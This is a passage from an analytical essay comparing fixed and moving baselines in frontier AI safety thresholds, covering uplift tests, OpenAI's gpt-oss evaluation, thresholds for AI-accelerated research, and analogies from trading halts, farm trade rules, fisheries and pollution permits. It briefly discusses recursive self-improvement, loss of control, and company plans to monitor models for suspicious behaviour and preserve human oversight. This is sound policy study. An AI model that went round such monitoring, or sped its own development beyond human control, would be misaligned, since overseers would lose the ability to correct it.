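Some critics reject this use of marginal risk altogether. They imagine a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The discovery of another equally careless laboratory wouldn't excuse the first.

The analogy works well for accidents but less well for misuse. A leak from one careless laboratory is just as harmful if a second laboratory is also careless, but a chatbot's dangerous advice is less valuable to an attacker who can get similar advice from a free model. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, biosecurity experts sometimes reason that one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, and AI companies do not.

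The critics also point out that only about three to ten developers are at the frontier, and that even a tenth of an unacceptable risk may be unacceptable. Each company calculates its own added risk as if the others' behaviour were fixed, so ten companies that each add one percentage point of risk in a month raise the total by ten points.

Defenders reply that people who build AI at cautious companies usually justify their work by saying that it makes a good outcome more likely, not that it adds little harm. That may be true, but it is a claim about benefits and needs its own evidence. The analysis of benefits that Anthropic requires is at least a place to present that evidence.

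How far competition would weaken companies' safeguards depends on their incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by relaxing its safeguards whatever the others do, so only outside enforcement is likely to stop them. In a stag hunt, each company prefers to keep strong safeguards as long as the others do. A risk large enough to kill a company's own staff probably makes the situation more like a stag hunt. Companies then mainly need assurance that the others will keep their safeguards, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors provides some. But Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether that promise applies.

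Courts may not accept the excuse that a competitor's model would have enabled the same harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have developed the cancer anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. An AI company that adopted a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that it had not foreseen the danger.

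### Open models as the baseline

The sixth commitment of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers security against theft and unauthorised access, exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief could download a better model for free. It also limits drift, because the exempt model has to be weaker than one already in circulation. But it could still go wrong if a model that is weaker overall is better at something dangerous. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for safeguards against misuse.

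OpenAI used other models as a baseline when it decided to release its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that an attacker would remove the safeguards and retrain the larger model to be more dangerous, so they did this themselves, making it as capable as they could at weapons-related biology tasks and hacking exercises.

The retrained gpt-oss was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the High level in both areas. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the models.

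Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is close to an absolute test, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below a threshold that does not depend on current competitors. Comparing it with other open models uses a moving baseline. OpenAI did not need its competitor clause, because a model below the High level doesn't require the safeguards that the clause would relax. But gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for the next open release, and that release's developer may have no similar model to test against that was already placed below a fixed threshold.

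Retraining the model was a strength of the study, because a test of gpt-oss with its safeguards intact would have shown only what users who left them in place could get from it.

### The clauses in practice

OpenAI would have to announce any use of its competitor clause, so its use should be easy to notice. The influence of rivals' models on OpenAI's ordinary reviews would be much harder to see. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it most feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take the lead, had not yet happened.

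OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in September 2026 and said the model required stronger safeguards. It did not use the classification to relax its rules. Later that month, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

Anthropic also slowed down when no commitment plainly required it to. In November 2026, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

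These decisions show that companies will sometimes accept a disadvantage, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a competitor released an equally dangerous model and kept taking its customers for a year.

Both companies now want common rules that would make such a choice less likely. OpenAI has proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not lose out commercially. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If every developer had to meet the same standard, a company would have much less reason to measure its safeguards against the weakest on the market.

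## Thresholds on how fast AI speeds up AI research

AI companies also set thresholds for how much their models speed up AI research. If models do more and more of the work of building better models, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, a process known as recursive self-improvement. New dangers might then appear faster than a company could test for them. Companies usually measure the rate of progress and compare it with a baseline rate, such as the pace of 2024 or the pace researchers would manage today without AI.

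| Company and version | What crosses the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress accelerating substantially | Historical rates |
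| Anthropic, February 2026 (3.0) | Two years of progress in one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 (3.1) | Double the rate of progress | The rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (3.4) | Double the rate of progress | Both that expected rate and the fastest extended rate seen without significant AI contributions |

### Five times the pace of 2024

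OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) uses 2024 for both of its baselines. At the High level, it requires stronger security. At the Critical level, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. The framework's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Its example of the accelerated time is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

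A model can also reach the Critical threshold by being a superhuman research scientist, whatever the pace of progress. OpenAI calls this capability the leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up the lagging indicator.

A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the lagging indicator would fire far too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is about right if "several months" means seven, because seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 35 months' worth. If it means three, the figure is only 15 months' worth. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase, nor does it define a generation precisely enough for an outsider to time one. The post adds that in the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model), self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside evaluator had examined.

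The post proposes an absolute threshold instead. OpenAI would stop when a model could complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This would remove the argument about baselines, but somebody would first have to design enough two-month tasks and pay people to attempt them.

### From ninefold to 81-fold

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. One threshold was for models that could fully automate entry-level research, and the other was for a dramatic acceleration in progress. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached even the entry-level threshold, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

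That month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic meant the rate of progress, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) illustrates the difference with numbers.

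Suppose that in a normal year, developers train their models with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up". Two normal years give 9 × 9, so a year at double the normal rate brings an 81-fold scale-up, not an 18-fold one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by g, a year at k times the normal rate multiplies it by g<sup>k</sup>.

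AI can probably speed up work on algorithms more easily than the building of chip factories and power stations. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as effective for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Algorithms normally become three times as effective each year, so a 27-fold (3<sup>3</sup>) gain is three years of normal progress in one.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Total | Normal years of progress |
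|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| Nine times as fast | 3× | 19,683× | 59,049× | 5 |

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to reach Anthropic's doubling, even if it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. It might not do that, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and twice as many ideas are less useful if they have to wait for the same machines. OpenAI's High level is closer to a productivity threshold, since it concerns the help each researcher gets. A company could pass it and still be well short of Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up isn't defined in terms of effective computing power, but if it were, it would be the last row of the table.

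A model also crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, a test that doesn't require a baseline speed.

### The same progress against different years

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

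| Baseline | Pace of the baseline | Pace needed for a doubling | 15 points a year, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 16 | 1.9 times |
| Since April 2024 | 15 points a year | 30 | 1.0 times |

An assessor who used the earlier pace would conclude that progress had almost doubled, while one who used the recent pace would see no acceleration. Most of the period from 2018 to 2024 came before the change, so the baseline in version 3.0 would have favoured the first answer.

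The index is only one possible measure of progress. Some abilities improve faster than others, and a one-point rise may not mean the same amount of progress at every level. Anthropic's rule also requires it to be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research rather than from more staff or computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning unlocked new abilities with less training. If such advances caused most of the acceleration, and people made most of them, even 16 points a year would not have met Anthropic's test.

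### Estimating the pace without AI

Using recent years as the baseline accounts for companies having far more money, staff and chips than in 2020, which might have sped up progress even if models had written no code. But models now write a lot of the code, so the recent pace includes their help.

A moving baseline that already includes AI's contribution can hide an acceleration altogether. Suppose progress runs at 10 points a year in one period, 19 in the next and 36 in the third, entirely because AI does more of the research each time. A threshold set at double the previous period's pace would never be reached, even though the pace has more than tripled overall.

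To avoid this, someone has to estimate how fast progress would be without AI, a counterfactual baseline like dynamic B<sub>0</sub>. AI companies could run a trial in which some researchers worked without AI for a few months, but this would measure productivity, and the companies would still have to estimate how productivity affects progress.

Version 3.1 relied entirely on such an estimate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds an observed rate, the fastest over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. Averaging over three generations reduces the chance that one lucky breakthrough sets the baseline. The observed rate also cannot rise as AI takes over more of the research, provided the company correctly identifies when AI's contributions became significant. If it puts that date too late, the baseline includes AI's early help and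 the threshold is too high.

The July revision can only make the rule harder to trigger, because progress now has to be twice as fast as both the fastest pace before AI helped and the pace there would be today without AI. Suppose that earlier pace was 8 points a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so the pace would now be 4 without AI, but AI keeps it at 8. This would count as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, because the pace is no faster than it used to be.

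Anthropic made this change deliberately. It argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration, and that if AI is only making up for a slowdown in other factors, the two may continue to cancel out. That is reasonable for this danger. But in the example, half the company's progress would already depend on AI. If the slowdown came from a chip shortage that later ended, the pace could jump quickly, and this trigger would have given the company no warning.

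### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up changed within a few weeks in autumn 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, and a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Including recent internal-only models raised the figure to about 1.9. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The estimate therefore depends on which models the assessor includes as well as on the baseline.

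*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and also interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

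According to thezvi, METR measured the speed-up against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 and put its plausible range at about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the threshold has been met. But METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the finding merely reflects their expectations.

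The comparison period matters here too, because it covers most of the months that Epoch had already found to be unusually fast. Doubling a pace of 15 points a year would give 30, nearly four times the pace before April 2024. This calculation is rough, because Epoch tracks the best models from all companies and METR studied Anthropic's, but it suggests that Anthropic would have found a doubling considerably earlier with a baseline from before 2024.

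In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Given this uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

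The two organisations also had to decide what had caused the acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. Much of the faster pace of 2025 could count towards the baseline if AI did not cause it, but should not if AI was already contributing significantly that year.

### A threshold met by forecast

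On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner reports that Anthropic judged the model not to have met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

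The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling, so the latest finding is that it expects one, not that it has measured a sustained one.

A forecast can be useful because test scores show that progress has accelerated only after researchers have built the models being tested. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The American warning that a fish stock is approaching an overfished condition is also a forecast.

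But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast. The filing does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from sharing forecasts for future models. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason, but readers have to trust the company's judgement. Admitting that a safety threshold has been met is normally awkward for a company, which makes the admission seem more credible, but just before a stock market listing investors might also take it as a sign that the company is ahead.

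Meeting the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to pause. Under its policy, the company plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of whether Claude has developed dangerous tendencies. The threshold also defines the "highly capable" models in Anthropic's promises about competitors, so those promises to delay could now apply if their other conditions hold.

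Anthropic was still working out the implications when it made the announcement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, it had earlier said that it did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

Later that month, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, and that Anthropic is introducing an experimental waiting period of its own. Enforcing such a rule would not require an estimate of how fast research would move without AI. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait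 about six, but neither would limit how much more capable each new model could be.

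## How fixed baselines go stale, and rules that combine both kinds

If a company compares every model with the tools of 2021, its competitors' releases can't raise the baseline. But a fixed line can change in effect while its wording stays the same. It becomes easier to cross if the measured quantity trends towards it, and harder if the quantity trends away. Stock markets and farm trade both have trigger rules old enough to show this.

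### A trading halt measured in points

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. The next year US exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading across the market to give buyers and sellers a pause in a panic. If the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, trading stopped for an hour. If it fell 400 points, trading stopped for two more hours.

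The baseline was the previous day's close, so it moved every day, but the margin was a fixed number of points. As the index rose, that margin became a smaller percentage of the index.

| Date | First halt | Share of the Dow | Second halt | Share of the Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points | 12% | 400 points | 19% |
| October 1996 | 250 points | 4.1% | 400 points | 6.6% |
| January 1997 | 250 points | 3.7% | 400 points | 6.0% |
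| 27 October 1997 | 350 points | 4.5% | 550 points | 7.1% |
| From April 1998 | About 900 points | 10% | About 1,800 points | 20% |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, explained the problem in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval To Proposed Rule Changes* (1997). On 8 March 1996 the Dow fell by as much as 217 points, or 3.85 per cent. Trading was heavy but orderly, yet a fall of 33 more points would have closed every market for an hour. The SEC therefore let the exchanges raise the triggers to 350 and 550 points.

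Rising prices soon made the new numbers outdated too. On 27 October 1997 the 350-point halt stopped trading for the first time, after a fall of 4.54 per cent. According to the SEC's *Division of Market Regulation Issues a Report* (1998), the Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, prices dropped to the 550-point threshold within 24 minutes, which closed the market early. The SEC thought fear of this second halt might have sped up the selling, in which case the outdated threshold helped to cause the kind of panic it was meant to calm.

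In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow. They would convert these percentages into points every quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month (SEC 1998). The new thresholds could move down as well as up, and the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker* reports a later quarter in which the first one dropped from 900 points to 800.

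The percentages also needed revising, though not because the index had risen. In May 2010 the market fell 9 per cent within a day and rebounded without reaching the first threshold. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) describes how the thresholds were lowered in response to 7, 13 and 20 per cent and applied to the S&P 500, a broader index. Falls of 7 per cent halted trading four times in March 2020.

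A rule that measures falls from the previous day's close still allows drift. If the market fell 6 per cent a day for ten days, it would lose 46 per cent of its value without a halt. This is acceptable because the halts are meant to interrupt sudden panics, not to keep share prices above a particular level. Fisheries limits and weapons thresholds concern levels, such as how many fish remain or how much help a novice can get, so a baseline that resets every day would suit them badly.

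### A trigger price from 1986–88

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Agriculture lets countries add a temporary duty to certain farm imports when prices fall or imports surge. The price trigger uses a fixed baseline, the average import price of 1986–88 in the importing country's own currency, while the volume trigger uses a moving baseline that follows recent imports.

Suppose a country paid an average of 200 crowns a tonne for wheat in 1986–88. If its currency later loses half its value, the same wheat costs 400 crowns. The price could then fall by 45 per cent, to 220 crowns, without reaching the fixed trigger price, leaving farmers with too little protection. If the currency holds its value but better farming methods bring the usual price down to 150 crowns, the trigger is met even in normal years, and farmers get too much protection. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization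 (FAO) describes both problems and mentions moving averages as one possible replacement for the fixed price.

A moving average can adjust too quickly. In another brief, the FAO cites studies that put the typical slump in commodity prices at 39 months. A three-year average would fall to the slump price before such a slump ended, so the trigger would stop working while farmers still needed it.

The volume trigger already uses a three-year average. Bhala (2003) writes it out as a formula:

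trigger volume = base level × average imports over the last three years + change in domestic consumption

The base level depends on what share of the country's consumption came from imports over those three years. According to the FAO, the level is 125 per cent if that share was 10 per cent or less, 110 per cent if it was between 10 and 30 per cent, and 105 per cent if it was above 30 per cent.

For example, imports might supply 7 per cent of a country's wheat and grow by 10 per cent a year, while consumption stays the same. Each year's imports are then about 121 per cent of the average of the previous three years, which is below the 125 per cent level, so the trigger doesn't fire. In the sixth year the average import share passes 10 per cent, the base level drops to 110 per cent, and the trigger fires. By then imports have grown by 77 per cent. If they had grown by only 2 per cent a year,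 the trigger would never have fired, even at the strictest level.

So the volume trigger drifts, but its margin narrows as the total grows. AI companies could use a narrowing margin too. For example, a company might allow a new model to add 10 points to novices' scores without safeguards while existing tools add less than 20, and only 5 points after that. In the earlier series of models that each added 8 points, the third would then need safeguards. Models that each added 4 points would still not need them.

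### When every new model crosses the line

As AI improves, new models approach and then far exceed a threshold set relative to 2021. Stock exchanges had a similar experience with a fixed rule that restricted computerised trading whenever the Dow moved 50 points. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that the restriction had applied 31 times that year by the middle of March. A trader complained that it was now happening "almost every day".

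A trigger that always fires can still be useful. Trading halts have to be rare because they stop a market, but every capable AI model may well need filters and protection against theft. In that case, the trigger has become a requirement for every such model. But it can no longer separate a model slightly better than the tools of 2021 from one that is vastly better, so it doesn't help a company decide which release needs unusual care.

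An alarm that goes off for every release also creates pressure for exceptions, especially for weak models whose safeguards stop few attackers. Staff may start to treat the alarm as paperwork. Anthropic replaced its entry-level threshold for AI research when it became hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold.

The exchanges faced this pressure after October 1997. According to FINRA, which oversees American brokers, the New York Stock Exchange temporarily changed its rule so that a 350-point fall after 3 p.m. no longer stopped trading. In a March 1998 letter, the Investment Company Institute, a trade body for mutual funds, "strongly" supported higher triggers, arguing that the existing ones no longer reflected extraordinary volatility (ICI 1998). The SEC's figures supported this argument. But regulated companies will seldom ask as eagerly for a stricter rule, so somebody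 has to check whether those who call a rule outdated simply find it inconvenient.

The simplest remedy is to add higher fixed lines instead of moving the old one. Trading halts have three levels, and OpenAI has a Critical level above its High level. When every new model reaches the lower line, the company applies that line's safeguards routinely and uses the higher line to tell models apart. This works only if the company defines the higher line before its models reach it.

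### A fixed limit with a moving target

Some rules combine a fixed baseline with a moving one. Neubauer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Considering ecosystem aspects when setting management targets for New Zealand’s fisheries*, tested a rule whose target moved with the environment while its limits stayed fixed. They simulated one species that lives up to 20 years and another that lives up to 60, running each scenario 500 times. In some scenarios, the supply of young fish gradually rose or fell.

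The target was 40 per cent of either static or dynamic B<sub>0</sub>. The soft limit stayed at 20 per cent of static B<sub>0</sub> and the hard limit at 10 per cent. Boats could fish at the full rate when the stock was at or above its target. The rate fell to two-thirds of the full rate at the soft limit and to zero at the hard limit.

When the supply of young fish rose, moving the target made little difference, because a stock above its target gets the same fishing rate however far above it is, and the catch grows with the stock under either target. When the supply fell, the moving target allowed more fishing and a higher average catch. But the stock often dropped below the fixed limits, and managers then had to cut the catch sharply until the stock recovered. Under the fixed target, boats fished more lightly, but the stock could never reach the target and stayed officially overfished.

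Neubauer and colleagues found little overall benefit in the combination. The moving target mainly changed the stock's official status and had much less effect on the fish or the catch.

The invented stock from the earlier sections shows how a moving target and a fixed limit can conflict. If poor conditions reduce the stock's unfished size from 20,000 tonnes to 9,100, a target of 40 per cent falls from 8,000 tonnes to 3,640, while the soft limit stays at 4,000. Managers would then be aiming for a size below the limit, where their own rules require a rebuilding plan. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that setting the target at a higher share of the moving baseline might be a compromise. A target of 55 per cent, for example, would be about 5,000 tonnes, which is above the limit.

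The simulations also somewhat favored the moving target, because they assumed that scientists knew the recent supply of young fish exactly. In a real fishery, scientists can estimate the size of a new year-class well only after boats have been catching it for some time. Misjudging a few years could therefore move the target even if the actual supply had not changed.

One strategy let the target move only when the supply of young fish had increased over ten years, so a decline could not relax it. An AI rule could similarly let the baseline fall but never rise. If DNA suppliers began to check their orders properly, ordinary tools would become less useful to a weapon maker, and the company would lower its baseline. The drawback is that the baseline would stay low even if ordinary tools later improved for reasons unrelated to AI.

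An AI company could also copy the fixed limit. It would compare each model with current tools to decide how thoroughly to test it, and keep an absolute cap on what it releases without further safeguards. As models improve, one would eventually be acceptable by comparison with current tools but exceed the cap. A company that had planned its releases around the comparison would then face a sudden stop, as the simulated boats did.

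### A budget for everything added

The US Clean Air Act limits the total pollution that successive new plants can add. In areas where the air already meets national standards, the baseline for a pollutant is roughly its level when someone first applies for a permit to build a major new source there. Pollution may then rise above that level by a set amount, called an increment, and each new plant uses up part of it. For nitrogen dioxide, the increment in most areas is 25 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a year.

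Suppose a valley has a baseline of 30 micrograms, so its ceiling is 55, and three companies apply in turn.

| Applicant | Would add | Total added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 11 | 11 | Permit |
| Cement works | 9 | 20 | Permit |
| Refinery | 8 | 28 | No permit as planned |

The refinery would pollute less than either of the other two plants, but only 5 micrograms are left. It has to redesign its plant or arrange for a 3-microgram cut in the power station's pollution. A rule that limited each plant to 12 micrograms would have allowed all three plants and any number of later ones.

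The national standard of about 100 micrograms is also an absolute limit, whatever the increment. In a valley with a baseline of 90, new plants could add only about 10.

The budget goes to whoever applies first, even if a later plant would be more useful. The baseline also includes pollution from factories that were already there, much as Australia's reference period may include the effects of earlier fishing. Officials use computer models to calculate how much pollution each plant adds to the air, so the account can be no more accurate than the models.

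AI has no equivalent of the official who keeps this account. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk, but someone would first have to add up that risk.

Contributions to a weapon maker's abilities do not add up the way pollution does, either. If two chatbots each raise novices' scores from 10 to 30, having both will probably not raise them to 50. A budget would therefore have to count the best score anyone can reach with the available tools, so a budget of 30 points over a baseline of 10 would be the same as an absolute cap of 40.

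Budgets make more sense for risks that accumulate with each model, such as accidents that injure ordinary users. A regulator could set a yearly limit on total risk and divide it among developers. That would require numerical estimates of each developer's risk, which developers don't have.

### Two results from every trial

If a trial has a second control group that is allowed to use existing AI, the company can report a new model's uplift over both pre-AI tools and existing AI. Suppose novices score 10 with pre-AI tools, 33 with existing AI and 38 with the new model. The company would report an uplift of 28 points over pre-AI tools and 5 points over existing AI.

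Comparing the two uplift figures can reveal problems with the trial. The control group with current AI tools has everything the other control group has and more, so it should do at least as well, and the uplift over current tools should not be the larger figure. If it is, the groups may have been too small, or the people with current tools may have used them badly.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) models whole risk scenarios in two separate stages. Analysts first use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice to estimate each step of an attack without language models. They then estimate how much the models add. The method needs adjusting for loss of control, because that risk does not exist without AI.

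When a company publishes two figures, the rule has to specify in advance how each will be used, because the more comparisons a company makes, the more likely it is that one of them looks reassuring. Williams and colleagues list other possible baselines, including human performance and a company's own previous model, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use a similar variety. For example, the uplift over pre-AI tools might determine the safeguards, and the uplift over current tools might determine how urgently outsiders need to examine the model.

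### Who changes the baseline, and on what evidence

Any of these designs may eventually need rebasing, and expecting regulators to review a baseline doesn't ensure that they will update it on time. The group of officials who recommended trading halts in 1988 expected regulators to review the trigger levels periodically. The SEC renewed the rules year after year, but the levels stayed the same until 1997.

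The 1997 order was stricter. The SEC approved the new levels for only one year and asked the exchanges for fresh recommendations within ten months. An expiry date makes it harder to leave an outdated level in place, because someone has to act to keep it.

A rule can also require a review after particular events. Since 2022, American exchanges have had to analyse any market-wide halt within six months, and to review the halt system after a 5 per cent fall, which is too small to stop trading. AI companies could have a similar duty when a model comes close to crossing a threshold. This would put near misses on the public record, which now includes few of them.

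The exchanges propose changes to their halts, but the SEC decides. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market, but in 2022 the SEC found the evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at the start of the day, which left no earlier trading to compare, and share prices usually settle down during the morning even without a halt. The SEC still made the rules permanent, because the halts had worked as designed and did not seem to have done any harm.

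An AI company that revises its own framework has no such check on its reasoning. Canada's revision of the northern cod limit had a milder version of this problem, because the same department employed the scientists and managed the fishery. It would be better if the company proposed a new baseline and a regulator, or at least an independent panel, accepted or rejected it.

Independent reviewers can be careless too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a check on one of its cybersecurity experts. Before sending him 12 probabilities to review, the researchers falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. Whoever appoints a rebasing panel could test it the same way.

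The rule should also state which evidence would justify a new baseline. An AI company might have a good case for one if cheaper equipment had made novices without AI much better at the test tasks. A rival's release of a dangerous model would not qualify, since counting it would turn the fixed baseline into a moving one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists events in advance for a related purpose, telling developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change in a model's training data, architecture, tools or form of release.

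Finally, anyone who changes a baseline should report the old and new results together. In 1996 Congressman Edward Markey worried that the proposed 550-point threshold was too lax, and the SEC noted that it was larger than the 508-point crash of 1987. The SEC could answer him because it had measured the drops in both points and percentages. The 508 points had been 22.6 per cent of the index in 1987, while 550 points had come to only about 8.2 per cent by 1996. An AI company that changes its baseline could likewise report results for its next few models against both the old and new baselines, so that readers can see whether a better result comes from a safer model or just from the new baseline.

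### A series of models under a combined rule

These parts can work together. Suppose novices score 10 out of 100 on a harmless laboratory task with today's ordinary tools and no AI. A group of companies adopts three lines:

- If a model raises the score to more than 20 (10 points above the tools without AI), the company must add safeguards.
- If it raises the score by more than 10 points over the best tools already available, outside evaluators must examine it before release.
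- If it raises the score above 40, the company may not release it until evaluators confirm that people who try to evade its safeguards still score 40 or less.

The second column gives scores for models without safeguards. The third column shows the best that novices can do using what is already available, with any safeguards in place.

| Release | Score | Best already available | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
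| First model | 16 | 10 | None |
| Second model | 24 | 16 | Safeguards |
| Third model | 38 | 18 | Safeguards and outside evaluation |
| Open-weight model from a developer outside the group | 35 | 22 | None, because the rule doesn't apply |
| Fourth model | 43 | 35 | Safeguards, and no release until evaluators confirm they hold |
| Small, cheap model | 21 | 35 | Safeguards |

The second model is only 8 points better than the first, so it would not have triggered a rule with only a moving baseline. The third is a large jump, so the moving baseline brings in outsiders when the company's own experience is least useful.

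The open-weight model then raises the moving baseline for everybody. The fourth model is the most dangerous so far, but it adds only 8 points to what is already available, so the moving line no longer fires, although the two fixed lines still do.

The drawback of the fixed baseline is that the small model needs safeguards even though anyone can download a much better one. An independent reviewer could exempt the small model without changing the baseline, on the same terms as the EU code's exemption from its security rules.

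Suppose cheap new laboratory kits raise the score without AI from 10 to 15. The reviewer accepts the evidence and moves the first line from 20 to 25, but leaves the cap at 40. Neither the second model nor the small one would need safeguards under the new baseline, and the reviewer publishes the results under both the old and new baselines. If novices had instead improved because of chatbot-written laboratory advice on the internet, the reviewer should refuse to move the line. In practice, both causes would probably contribute, and the reviewer would have to estimate how much of the improvement came from each.

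If a developer outside the group releases an open-weight model that scores 45, the cap would no longer limit what the public can do, and the reviewer would have no good option. Raising the cap to 45 would let the total gradually rise again, while keeping it would commit the companies to expensive safeguards that attackers could avoid by downloading the free model. The reviewer would probably do best to keep the cap until there is evidence of how many attackers have switched, because a company can remove a safeguard later but cannot undo an attack.
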